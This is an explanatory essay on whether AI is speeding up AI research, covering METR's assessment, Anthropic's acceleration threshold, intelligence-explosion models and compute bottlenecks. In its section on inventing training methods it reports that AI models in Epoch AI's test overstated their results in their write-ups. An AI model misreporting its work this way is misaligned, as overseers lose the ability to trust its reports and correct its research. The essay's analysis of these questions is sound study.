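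In a comment on METR's findings in the thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposes a cause other than AI assistance for the recent speed-up in Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn through large-scale trial and error to work through a problem before they answer. Nobody credited that speed-up to AI doing research, because the AI agents of the time were too weak. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when they also began to improve about twice as fast. If AI assistance had doubled the pace a second time, the best models in the industry would now be improving four times as fast as before 2024, and they aren't. Anthropic's speed-up may therefore have come from reasoning training, as OpenAI's did a year earlier.

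This explanation fits the public scores, and METR partly agrees with it about late 2025 but gives a different reason why progress has stayed so fast since then. METR had internal evidence about this and nostalgebraist did not, so METR's answer deserves more weight, though less than it would if others could examine the evidence.

METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life" that suggested it might soon. Most of the speed-up that METR attributes to AI must therefore have come from AI assisting researchers and doing research tasks that people set.

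### Code, spending and work led by AI

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on how much their staff use AI. In June 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged into its software, and that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per quarter as one did between 2021 and 2025. Anthropic's figures came out within days of its filing to go public, and nobody had audited them.

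Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* warns that the eightfold rise in code is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality. An AI may write ten lines where a careful engineer would write two, and the code may be for an experiment not worth running. Even if all the code were useful, programming is only one part of research. Code output could therefore rise eightfold while the pace of progress only doubles.

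Two of Anthropic's tests are better evidence of what Claude can do alone. On the hardest and least clearly specified coding tasks, Claude succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In the other test, each new model tries to make training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. The execution is impressive, but the task suits AI well because a computer can measure the result and people have already decided that the code is worth speeding up.

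*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), an essay by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, gives a figure that comes closer to measuring autonomous research. Citing a September post by Anthropic, Patel writes that Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. The actual speedup is probably larger, because AI also helps with the work that people lead. But AI's share of the discoveries may be smaller than its share of the work, since people may hand over routine projects first.

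Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolates Anthropic's trend and projects that Claude will be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and will plausibly be close to fully automating it by the end of that year. The trend covers only about six months, and the projection assumes that the trend will continue through the tasks that are hardest to hand over to AI.

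Patel reports that the 10% of OpenAI researchers who use AI coding agents most went from about $1,000 worth a day in early summer to more than $7,000 worth by late August. They presumably wouldn't run so many agents if they got nothing from them. But spending is an input, and it would also rise if researchers ran the same job many times and kept the best result, or let agents work longer on less valuable problems. The figures also cover only the heaviest users, so they are a poor guide to the company as a whole.

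### Can AI invent a better method?

Two studies in 2026 tested research ability more directly, and their results were much less encouraging. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that humans had recently developed and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models' write-ups overstated their results.

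Two newer models did better but still did not fully solve the task. Because they already knew of the human method, their scores are poor evidence about whether AI can invent such a method. The scores do suggest that difficulties remained even when a model had the main idea.

Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents two research questions that human researchers had studied in work not yet published, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two projects are a very small sample, but the outcome is consistent with Epoch AI's. The agents could build and run the experiments but did not turn them into research that experts would accept.

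The overstated write-ups may be as much of an obstacle as the lack of good ideas. In an autonomous loop, the next experiment depends on what the AI concluded from the last one. If it mistakes a weak result for a strong one, it will use more computing power on a dead end. To prevent this, a human researcher has to check its work, which takes up some of the time that automation was supposed to save.

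Neither study contradicts METR's estimate, because a company can double its pace if AI quickly carries out many small improvements that people have thought of. Epoch AI's comparison is also demanding, since it uses a human method that succeeded, and most ideas that human researchers try do not. Such tests also go out of date quickly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update METR published on 20 November, concluded that public models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

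### Is AI research like mathematics?

Patel thinks that the missing abilities may not matter much. He expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within a couple of months. He expects this to lead to AI at least as good as the best experts in every field by 2030. His main reason is AI's progress in mathematics. In 2024, models could barely solve high-school competition problems. In 2026, one of OpenAI's systems took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that mathematicians chose in 2000.

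Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel accepts this but replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without being able to do either. He also argues that the ability to solve well-scoped problems is worth more in AI research than in mathematics. Mathematicians want to understand their subject, so a new concept can matter more than any number of proofs. AI companies mainly want more efficient training and more capable models, and they will use a method that works even if nobody can explain why.

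Patel's example is the transformer. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher he knows, believes people could have invented it two years earlier because many of the ideas it needed were already in use. An AI system that can draw on the whole literature and keep trying combinations might find such inventions sooner. Still, it is much easier to see which ideas belong together after somebody has combined them. In 2015 a researcher would have had to find that combination among a very large number of others, most of them useless, and testing each one would have required computing power.

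Another objection is that AI research has no reliable equivalent of a proof checker. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers Cindy Wu, who argues that most of the work lies in defining a measure of progress that a model can't satisfy by cheating. Patel points to measures that are hard to dispute, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He adds that good methods tend to transfer to other tasks. For example, researchers developed the transformer to improve translation, and it later proved useful for generating images.

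Patel makes a similar argument about data. He and a Princeton student, Jerry Han, compared training datasets and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training than better model designs did. Pre-training is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The data improved mostly because researchers found better ways to filter it and to generate artificial examples. Machine-learning researchers do this work without expertise in other fields, so an automated AI researcher might be able to do it.

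Patel is probably right that much of AI research has measures of success clear enough for AI to work on. But Epoch AI's test had such a measure, and the two models that did not know the answer still fell far short of the human method. A model's success at mathematics is therefore only moderate evidence that it will soon be able to invent training methods. Checking an idea also takes longer and costs more in AI research than in mathematics, because it requires experiments on scarce chips.

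### Would progress go on accelerating?

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, argues that the doubled pace hides a much larger change. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Cotra uses the speed of progress to estimate how much research labour produced it.

AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. Compute has not been growing faster than before, so software has to account for the whole speed-up. If the two used to contribute equally, software progress must have become three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double. If software used to contribute two thirds, it must have become 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it.

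Software progress in turn depends on researchers' labour and on compute for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two are about equally important, which makes the speed of progress proportional to the square root of labour:

speed of software progress ∝ labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

To make software progress 2 to 3 times as fast without extra compute, a company then needs 4 to 9 times as much labour. It needs still more to sustain that pace, because faster research uses up the easier discoveries sooner. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now has to multiply researchers' labour by about ten, as if each researcher had ten days to work for every day that passed.

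Anthropic's staff have informally reported a multiplier of about 12, which Cotra finds surprisingly close to the estimate of ten. This agreement is weak support for the estimate. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) criticised the company's use of a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that such questions are hard to answer accurately. The estimate also depends heavily on the assumption that research speed grows with the square root of labour. If the exponent on labour were 0.7 instead of 0.5, a speed-up of 2 to 3 would need only about 3 to 5 times as much labour.

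If better AI keeps multiplying researchers' labour, and the extra labour keeps producing better AI, the speed-up compounds. Cotra's simple extrapolation of this loop reaches superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within a year. She calls the extrapolation naive. It starts from a single year of faster progress, and whether the loop will keep strengthening is disputed.

The technology writer Ramez Naam had reached nearly the opposite conclusion in September. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself, let alone run away. On a simple reading, each improvement in AI now leads to a further improvement only a tenth to a fifth as large. An initial gain of 10% would then lead to another 1 or 2%, followed by ever smaller gains, for a total of about 11 to 12.5%. This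 is much more pessimistic than the historical estimates of r, most of which are above 1 before accounting for experiment compute.

Naam argues that real AI research is harder than benchmarks suggest, that impressive gains in AI bring sharply diminishing returns, and that companies need exponentially more resources to keep progress at the same pace. Better AI may therefore be necessary just to prevent a slowdown. Naam still expects AI to progress faster than nearly any other technology, and he warns that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it and that he could be doing the same.

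Naam also wrote that there were no signs of acceleration. METR's assessment, published six weeks later, is evidence against this, and Naam does not appear to have published a reply to it. On 20 November the economics writer Noah Smith, who had published Naam's September essay on his blog, summarised the debate in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026) and still cited that essay for Naam's position.

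METR's figures are weaker evidence against Naam's estimate of the loop's strength. Even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself, progress can speed up for a while as AI takes over more research tasks. The pace would level off once little was left to automate. If it instead kept rising while compute grew no faster than before, that would be stronger evidence against Naam's estimate.

Davidson makes a similar distinction in *Updates from METR report* (2026). He takes METR's findings as strong evidence that full automation of AI research is closer than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating. He divides the feedback loop into three steps: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour produces more effective research, and more effective research produces better AI. He now thinks the first step looks much stronger. On the second, he takes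 the doubled pace to show that extra labour helps at least somewhat without extra compute, though compute could still become a bottleneck later. The third looks slightly stronger to him because some recent progress came from discoveries, such as reasoning training, that gave large gains for the effort. He thinks whether progress would keep accelerating "still could go either way", but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even without further acceleration.

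### Ideas, execution and Anthropic's threshold

Many AI researchers expected AI to take over the work of carrying out research ideas before the work of coming up with them. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from AI companies, universities and other organisations in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described roughly the same path, in which AI first makes human researchers faster, then handles parts of a project by itself while people set the direction, and finally runs complete cycles of research. One researcher at a leading company thought a model that was really good at coding would already be almost very good at machine-learning research.

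Anthropic in late 2026 seems to be mostly at the middle stage. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about what would follow the last stage, and those at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies. The company researchers know more about how the work is done there, but they may have joined because they expected rapid progress. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, and some were chosen because they had published on self-improving AI, so the interviews are a better guide to the arguments than to opinion in the field.

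Anthropic's July 2026 safety policy, as Cotra summarises it, sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches it if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if the cause is plausibly AI's automation of research rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs.

In its public risk report in August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less certain in the confidential version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Its central estimate there was a speed-up of just under 2 times, and it considered a figure above 2 plausible, though it thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the confidential version that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97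 times. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

By early November, Anthropic had stated in the filing for its public share offering that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra thinks it already has. If nostalgebraist is right about reasoning training, the company may have doubled its pace without meeting the requirement about what caused the doubling. Neither requirement mentions autonomy, so Anthropic could cross the threshold while people still choose every research question and check every important result.

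## Does scarce computing power stop the acceleration?

Suppose 2,000 human researchers share a million chips for their experiments, or 500 each. If 20 million automated researchers take over the same chips, every 20 of them have to share one. The simplest form of the loop equation counts the researchers but not the chips they use. If a shortage of chips slows discovery enough, software progress can't accelerate on fixed hardware even when r is above 1. How much it slows discovery depends on how far careful thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has reliably estimated.

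### What the experiments are for

AI researchers can rarely predict whether a change to a training method will help, so they train one model with the change and one without it and compare the two. They then repeat the test on larger models to see whether the gain persists. These trials use far more compute than the training of finished products. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024. The other 90% went into training that did not directly produce a released model. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

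Automated researchers and their experiments both need chips, so a company with a fixed supply has to choose between running more researchers and running more experiments.

### Adding compute to the loop

In Whitfill and Wu's model, research effort E has two inputs. One is research compute, K. The other is cognitive labour, L, the thinking that human or automated researchers do. A standard formula from economics combines them:

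E = [γ × K^s + (1−γ) × L^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ−1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) sets how much compute matters relative to labour, and the elasticity of substitution σ (sigma) measures how easily one can replace the other. If σ is above 1, a company short of chips can compensate with more thinking, for instance by choosing its experiments more carefully. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input limits the result. At exactly 1, the formula becomes E = K^γ × L^(1−γ).

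This E goes into the loop equation, dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ. After full automation, L grows in proportion to software quality A, while K stays fixed. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for an explosion in each of three cases.

When σ is below 1, s is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, and E approaches a ceiling that depends on K. With σ = 0.5, equal weights, and units in which both inputs start at 1, the formula is E = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L). If K stays at 1, ten times as much labour raises E to 1.82, a thousand times as much raises it to 1.998, and no amount raises it past 2. Once E has stopped growing, progress can accelerate only if β is below zero, which would mean that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion.

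When σ is 1, there is no ceiling, but extra labour counts for less. E grows as A^(1−γ), so progress accelerates only if (1−γ)λ is larger than β. With Chan and colleagues' λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01, the acceleration disappears once compute's share γ exceeds about 28%. At a share of 20%, progress still accelerates, but each doubling of software quality takes 93% as long as the one before, and a tenfold speed-up takes about four and a half years instead of 17 months.

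When σ is above 1, the labour term eventually dominates and E grows in proportion to L. Acceleration again requires λ to exceed β, or r to be above 1, as it would if compute did not matter.

The table shows how research effort responds to extra labour at several values of σ, with equal weights and a fixed amount of compute.

| σ | Twice the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
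| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.37 | 3.3 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 6.0 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 35 | no limit |

These numbers only illustrate the formula, but there is some evidence about the weight γ. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company minimises its costs, each input's share of the budget equals its share in producing research. Ho and Whitfill use OpenAI's 2024 spending to put compute's share at 59% to 75%, more than twice the 28% threshold. This is why their effective returns fell about threefold. If σ is 1 and companies minimise their costs, the historical estimates therefore point to a slowdown.

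### Two opposite answers from the same budgets

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the way AI companies divide their spending between people and chips. Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024 and contain 27 observations, each for one company in one year. For a company that minimises its costs,

ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant,

where H is the number of staff, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The value of σ thus shows how strongly companies shift towards chips when chips get cheaper relative to people. The result is 2.58, so a 1% rise in wages relative to compute prices goes with about 2.6% more compute per employee. Taken at face value, this means that researchers and chips replace one another easily, and that a shortage of chips would not stop an explosion.

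The second version of Whitfill and Wu's model replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, meaning experiments about as large as the training runs for its best models. The estimate of σ is then about −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

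The two versions disagree because they use different prices. Over the decade, compute became much cheaper relative to wages, yet companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on it. This suggests that compute is a good substitute for researchers, since buyers who spend more of their money on something as it gets cheaper are usually switching to it from something else. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages did. If companies were devoting more of their budgets to experiments that were getting more expensive, they probably can't do without them. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need a certain amount of compute or a certain number of experiments whose size grows with the largest models.

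Whitfill and Wu have somewhat better data for the first version. But if that version were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should have left σ unchanged, and instead it fell from 2.58 to about zero. The first version's estimate is also less stable. It drops to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, when Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when they calculate compute prices differently, which would mean that compute eventually caps research effort. The second version's estimate is close to zero or below it in every check.

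Companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, which is a serious weakness in both versions. Whitfill and Wu took a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. The ratio is hard to reconcile with the estimate that 90% of OpenAI's development compute went into experiments, although the two may define research differently. An error of the same factor every year would not affect σ. The assumption that the ratio never changed is more damaging, especially in the second version, which calculates the number of near-frontier experiments from this ratio and so holds constant one of the two inputs whose relationship it is supposed to measure.

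Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. A year later, in a paper with Cunningham and others, they described their earlier findings as inconclusive. Better data may be coming, since Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five leading developers use for research, training and inference.

### Davidson's case against the bottleneck

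Before anyone had estimated σ for AI research, sceptics borrowed figures from other industries, such as the 0.7 that one study found for American manufacturing. Davidson replies to the sceptics in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), first calculating what such figures would mean for AI. If the pace of progress is proportional to research effort and the two inputs have equal weight, a σ of 0.7 limits software progress to about six times its present pace, however many superintelligent researchers a company has. Economists' other estimates imply limits between 2 and 100 times the present pace.

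Davidson considers a limit below 10 implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible. Researchers with almost unlimited time to think could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop the unpromising ones early and make every part of the software more efficient. A washing-machine factory has far fewer such opportunities. He therefore expects a σ between 0.83 and 1.

He also doubts that the economic estimates apply at all. They come from settings in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas automation could multiply research labour by many thousands. In the table, doubling labour raises research effort to between 1.33 and 1.47 times its original level for every σ listed, so the values are hard to distinguish using such data. With unlimited labour, the increase ranges from a doubling to no limit, depending on σ.

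The estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, while AIs doing research could become more intelligent and think faster. In a survey Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one. Their median answer was six times. Estimates of σ tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast-thinking AI could reorganise its research within days or weeks.

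His most important reply is that K should measure the experiments researchers can run, rather than the chips they have. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Both inputs then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the explosion again depends only on whether r is above 1.

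This fails if researchers need near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for experiments and main training runs by the same proportion. A company that keeps training the best model its compute allows can therefore run no more near-frontier experiments than before. Davidson answers that the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI compute. If such experiments had been a bottleneck, software progress should have slowed, but it did not.

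That is strong evidence against a σ near zero, since no number of extra researchers could have made up for the lost experiments. It is weaker evidence against a σ of 0.7, because the research workforce grew quickly in the same years and could have made up for part of the loss. Davidson's other replies mostly show that factories are a poor guide to AI research. They give less support for a σ close to 1, which he bases largely on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers.

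Even within Davidson's preferred range, the value of σ matters much more once labour has grown a lot. With 100 times as much labour, research effort is 6 times as large if σ is 0.83 and 10 times as large if σ is 1. With 100,000 times as much labour, it is about 20 or 316 times as large, respectively. Davidson concludes that a compute bottleneck probably wouldn't prevent an explosion's early stages but could well stop it after the first few tenfold improvements.

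He gives a 10 to 40% probability that software alone could make training 100,000 times as efficient within a year. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, who expects strong bottlenecks, puts the probability of roughly the same event at about 15%. Their views are closer than their arguments suggest, since both think the most extreme version of a software explosion is unlikely but not ruled out by limited compute.

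### Algorithms that pay off only at large scale

Scarce compute can also limit progress by restricting the size of the main training run, because some algorithms, like the transformer, help mainly in large runs. The most direct evidence comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), in which Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small language models with a modern transformer and with the LSTM, the design that transformers replaced.

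In training runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM, and in runs 30 times larger it was 26 times as efficient. Extending the trend to 10^23 operations implies a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of this gain comes from two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. The other improvements that Gundlach and colleagues examined helped about equally at every scale and added very little.

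*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports a similar pattern. In its tests, algorithms that depend on scale did nothing for a small model or made it slightly worse, while the others helped at every size. The most valuable advances tended to depend on scale. All the scale-dependent advances it analysed changed the attention mechanism, the part of a transformer that determines how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others.

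If this pattern is general, better algorithms may achieve little for a company whose training runs can't grow. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme model. The capability of an AI system, C, depends on the quality of its algorithms, A, and on training compute, T:

C = min(A, T) × T

Suppose T stays at 100. Raising A from 10 to 100 raises C from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does not increase C, because the company lacks the compute to use the better algorithms. Automated researchers could then keep making discoveries for years without making their successors more capable.

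Ho, writing in Epoch AI's newsletter, thinks scale-dependence matters but warns against relying on one study. Gundlach and colleagues' largest runs used about 10^18 operations, so they had to extrapolate across a 100,000-fold range to reach the figure of 20,000. They did not test training after the main run, and they relied on earlier literature for the effect of better data. Their results imply that efficiency improves about 2.2-fold a year, while Ho's best guess for all software progress, including better data and training after the main run, is tenfold a year. He thinks better data probably explains why models improved a great deal in the year before February 2026 without much growth in training compute. An automated research team might therefore make rapid progress by improving data, though gains from data could also depend on scale.

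Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way around the shortage of computing power. Developers may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. A company with a fixed stock of chips would have a reason to look for algorithms that get more out of a training run of the same size, as university researchers with few chips already do to some extent. Nobody knows how many such algorithms remain to be found. Ho suspects that they are hard to find, since researchers would probably have found them already if they weren't, but he accepts that much better researchers might succeed.

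### Can small experiments replace large ones?

Scale-dependence also makes good ideas harder to recognise. A researcher who had tested the transformer only on tiny models would have seen a modest gain and might have moved on. Conversely, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Some ideas are useful only at large scale. Reasoning training would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, but it became very important with models the size of GPT-4.

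Researchers already predict how a much larger model will perform by training a series of small models and fitting a curve, known as a scaling law, to the results. Chan and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed. They take scaling laws as evidence that better extrapolation is possible, but note that researchers may learn less and less from experiments that use little compute as the largest models grow.

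The disagreement is largely about whether automated researchers could keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a company that can extrapolate reliably from experiments a thousandth of the size of its largest runs can perform a thousand times as many. This makes research faster, but as long as the factor stays at 1,000, it changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion. To escape the bottleneck, automated researchers would have to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments, going from a thousandth of full size to a millionth and then further. Each step is harder to check, because only a large training run can prove that an extrapolation works.

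Today's AI agents may run out of research ideas before they run out of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR test in which agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model, a task on which experiments are cheap. The agents found improvements easily at first, but their progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars had been spent on experiments and on running the agents. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at a cost of roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' curve comes from a single run, but it suggests that chips might become the bottleneck only once AI had become better at research.

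### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of historical data will achieve little, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They propose giving randomly chosen researchers different compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. If groups with small budgets did nearly as well as groups with large ones, scarce chips would be much less of an obstacle. They also propose testing many algorithms at a range of sizes to see how often success in small runs predicts success in large ones. Another set of experiments would measure the gains from better data and better algorithms separately, which historical comparisons can't do because the two changed together.

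The main difficulty is that testing whether small results hold at the largest scale requires a training run that only a few companies can afford. Those companies also hold most of the existing evidence. In Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026), James Tillman and Davidson discuss the case for making that evidence public.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest a trial in which companies randomly vary both the labour and the compute that their teams receive. As cheaper alternatives, they suggest running the trial with AI labour instead of human labour, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both.

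The survey would be easy to run, but it would provide little information about σ. As the table shows, doubling labour multiplies research effort by 1.33 if there is hardly any substitution and by 1.47 if substitution is easy, and no manager can judge that difference reliably. With 100 times as much labour, the range is from 2 to 35. No company could hire 100 times as many people for a trial, but it could run 100 times as many AI agents on a fixed budget for experiments. A trial with AI agents is therefore much more promising, provided the agents are good enough at research for the result to carry over to better agents.

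### Who has the chips?

The supply of AI chips is still growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. The total installed stock is growing at a similar rate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* puts the stock at the equivalent of more than 15 million H100s, the Nvidia chip that led the 2023 surge. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, while the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The number of automated researchers that the world's chips could run is therefore rising faster than the computing power available for their experiments.

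Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of this stock at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone owns about a quarter of all the compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these five companies for access to chips, Epoch AI notes. China's computing sites are much smaller. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

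Leading developers have nevertheless increased their compute faster than the world has. OpenAI's grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, while the global stock tripled in 2025, and much of the world's AI compute still lies outside the top laboratories, according to Epoch AI. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute between July and September 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. A developer at the start of a takeoff could thus get more chips without waiting for new factories, either by renting a larger share of the existing stock or by reassigning chips that serve its paying customers. Each step raises K only once, and renting more also requires the owners to agree.

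### A large stock or a growing one?

If σ is above 1, or equals 1 and compute's share is small enough, a large stock of chips is sufficient for progress to accelerate. The number of chips determines the initial speed of progress, and the software loop then increases it.

If σ is below 1, a large stock can still produce a burst of progress. Suppose σ is 0.83, the two inputs have equal weight, and automation raises the number of researchers from 2,000 to 20 million. Let progress be proportional to research effort, and let β be 1. On the first day, software improves about 15 times as fast as before. Its quality then doubles four times in about five months, which would have taken 18 months at the earlier pace of one doubling every 4.5 months. By then the easier discoveries have been made and research effort has risen only a little further, so the fifth doubling takes nearly five months, about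 as long as a doubling took before automation. This calculation overstates the burst, because it ignores the limits on how many researchers can usefully work at once.

If the stock of chips kept growing, progress would continue after the burst, but steady growth in chips is not enough to make it accelerate. When compute is the limiting input, research effort can in the long run grow only as fast as the number of chips, and software then improves at r times the chips' growth rate. With an r of 1.39 and a stock that grows 2.6-fold a year, software would improve about 3.8-fold a year. Software now doubles every 4.5 months, or about 6.3-fold a year, so in this case today's growth in chips would not sustain the present pace. For progress to keep accelerating, the growth rate of the chip stock would itself have to keep rising, which would require factories and power stations as well as software.

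## Must AI act in the world to become superhuman?

AI can do research on its developer's own chips with very little ability to act in the world, and it may need no more than that to surpass every human at AI research. It could need much more to surpass people at medicine, management or persuasion, because people learn these skills partly by trying things and seeing what happens. AI that improves itself entirely inside a data centre might therefore become far superhuman in some fields and be mediocre in others.

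### Tasks a computer can check

A machine can teach itself a task if it can attempt the task many times and tell which attempts succeeded. The program AlphaZero mastered chess in four hours by playing against itself, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer. In mathematics, a model can similarly write many problems, attempt them and keep the solutions that pass a check. The next model then trains on those solutions. This works because checking a solution is usually easier than finding one.

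AI research shares much of this advantage. In his Forethought essay on data bottlenecks, Davidson adds that an AI company also benefits from full access to the work it wants to automate. If its AI is bad at some part of research, the developers can watch it fail at the real job and build exercises around that failure. To do this for surgery or steelmaking, they would need help from a hospital or a steelworks.

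Some parts of AI research are still hard for AI systems to practise. There is plenty of data on programming but much less on choosing promising research questions, so Davidson thinks a shortage of data could significantly delay full automation. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI governance organisation GovAI, told Transformer that research also depends on skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and running computing clusters the size of small cities. People with these skills have often never written down what they know.

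A model that needs many examples may also understand its own inventions poorly. Today's models understand the transformer because people have published millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it. If AI invents a replacement, no such library will exist. Davidson calls this problem a "paradigm tax". AI could write the missing tutorials, but that would take time and computing power.

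Davidson would be surprised if all these data problems made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. He thinks progress would still accelerate, because the problems would slow each new method by roughly the same factor. If every doubling of software quality took 50% longer, the tenfold speed-up that took 17 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation would take about 26 months. But nobody has shown that the slowdown factor would stay the same. Each doubling in that calculation takes 76% as long as the one before, so the acceleration would disappear if the factor grew by about a third with every doubling.

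### Skills that may need practice

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes the fullest case that automated AI research would not quickly produce AI that is superhuman in general. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Reed expects an isolated AI to keep improving at its own tests without becoming able to cure Alzheimer's disease or run a large company. He would welcome this outcome, and invites readers to discount his argument for that reason.

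Reed argues that code is the product of programming, so a model that learns to predict code also learns to program. For most other work, the available text consists of descriptions and advice, not records of the steps people took. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. One of his examples is the game Dominion. There is plenty of strategy advice online, and Claude can write compellingly about the game, but it isn't great at playing it. Even a model that learned far more from each example would still need some examples.

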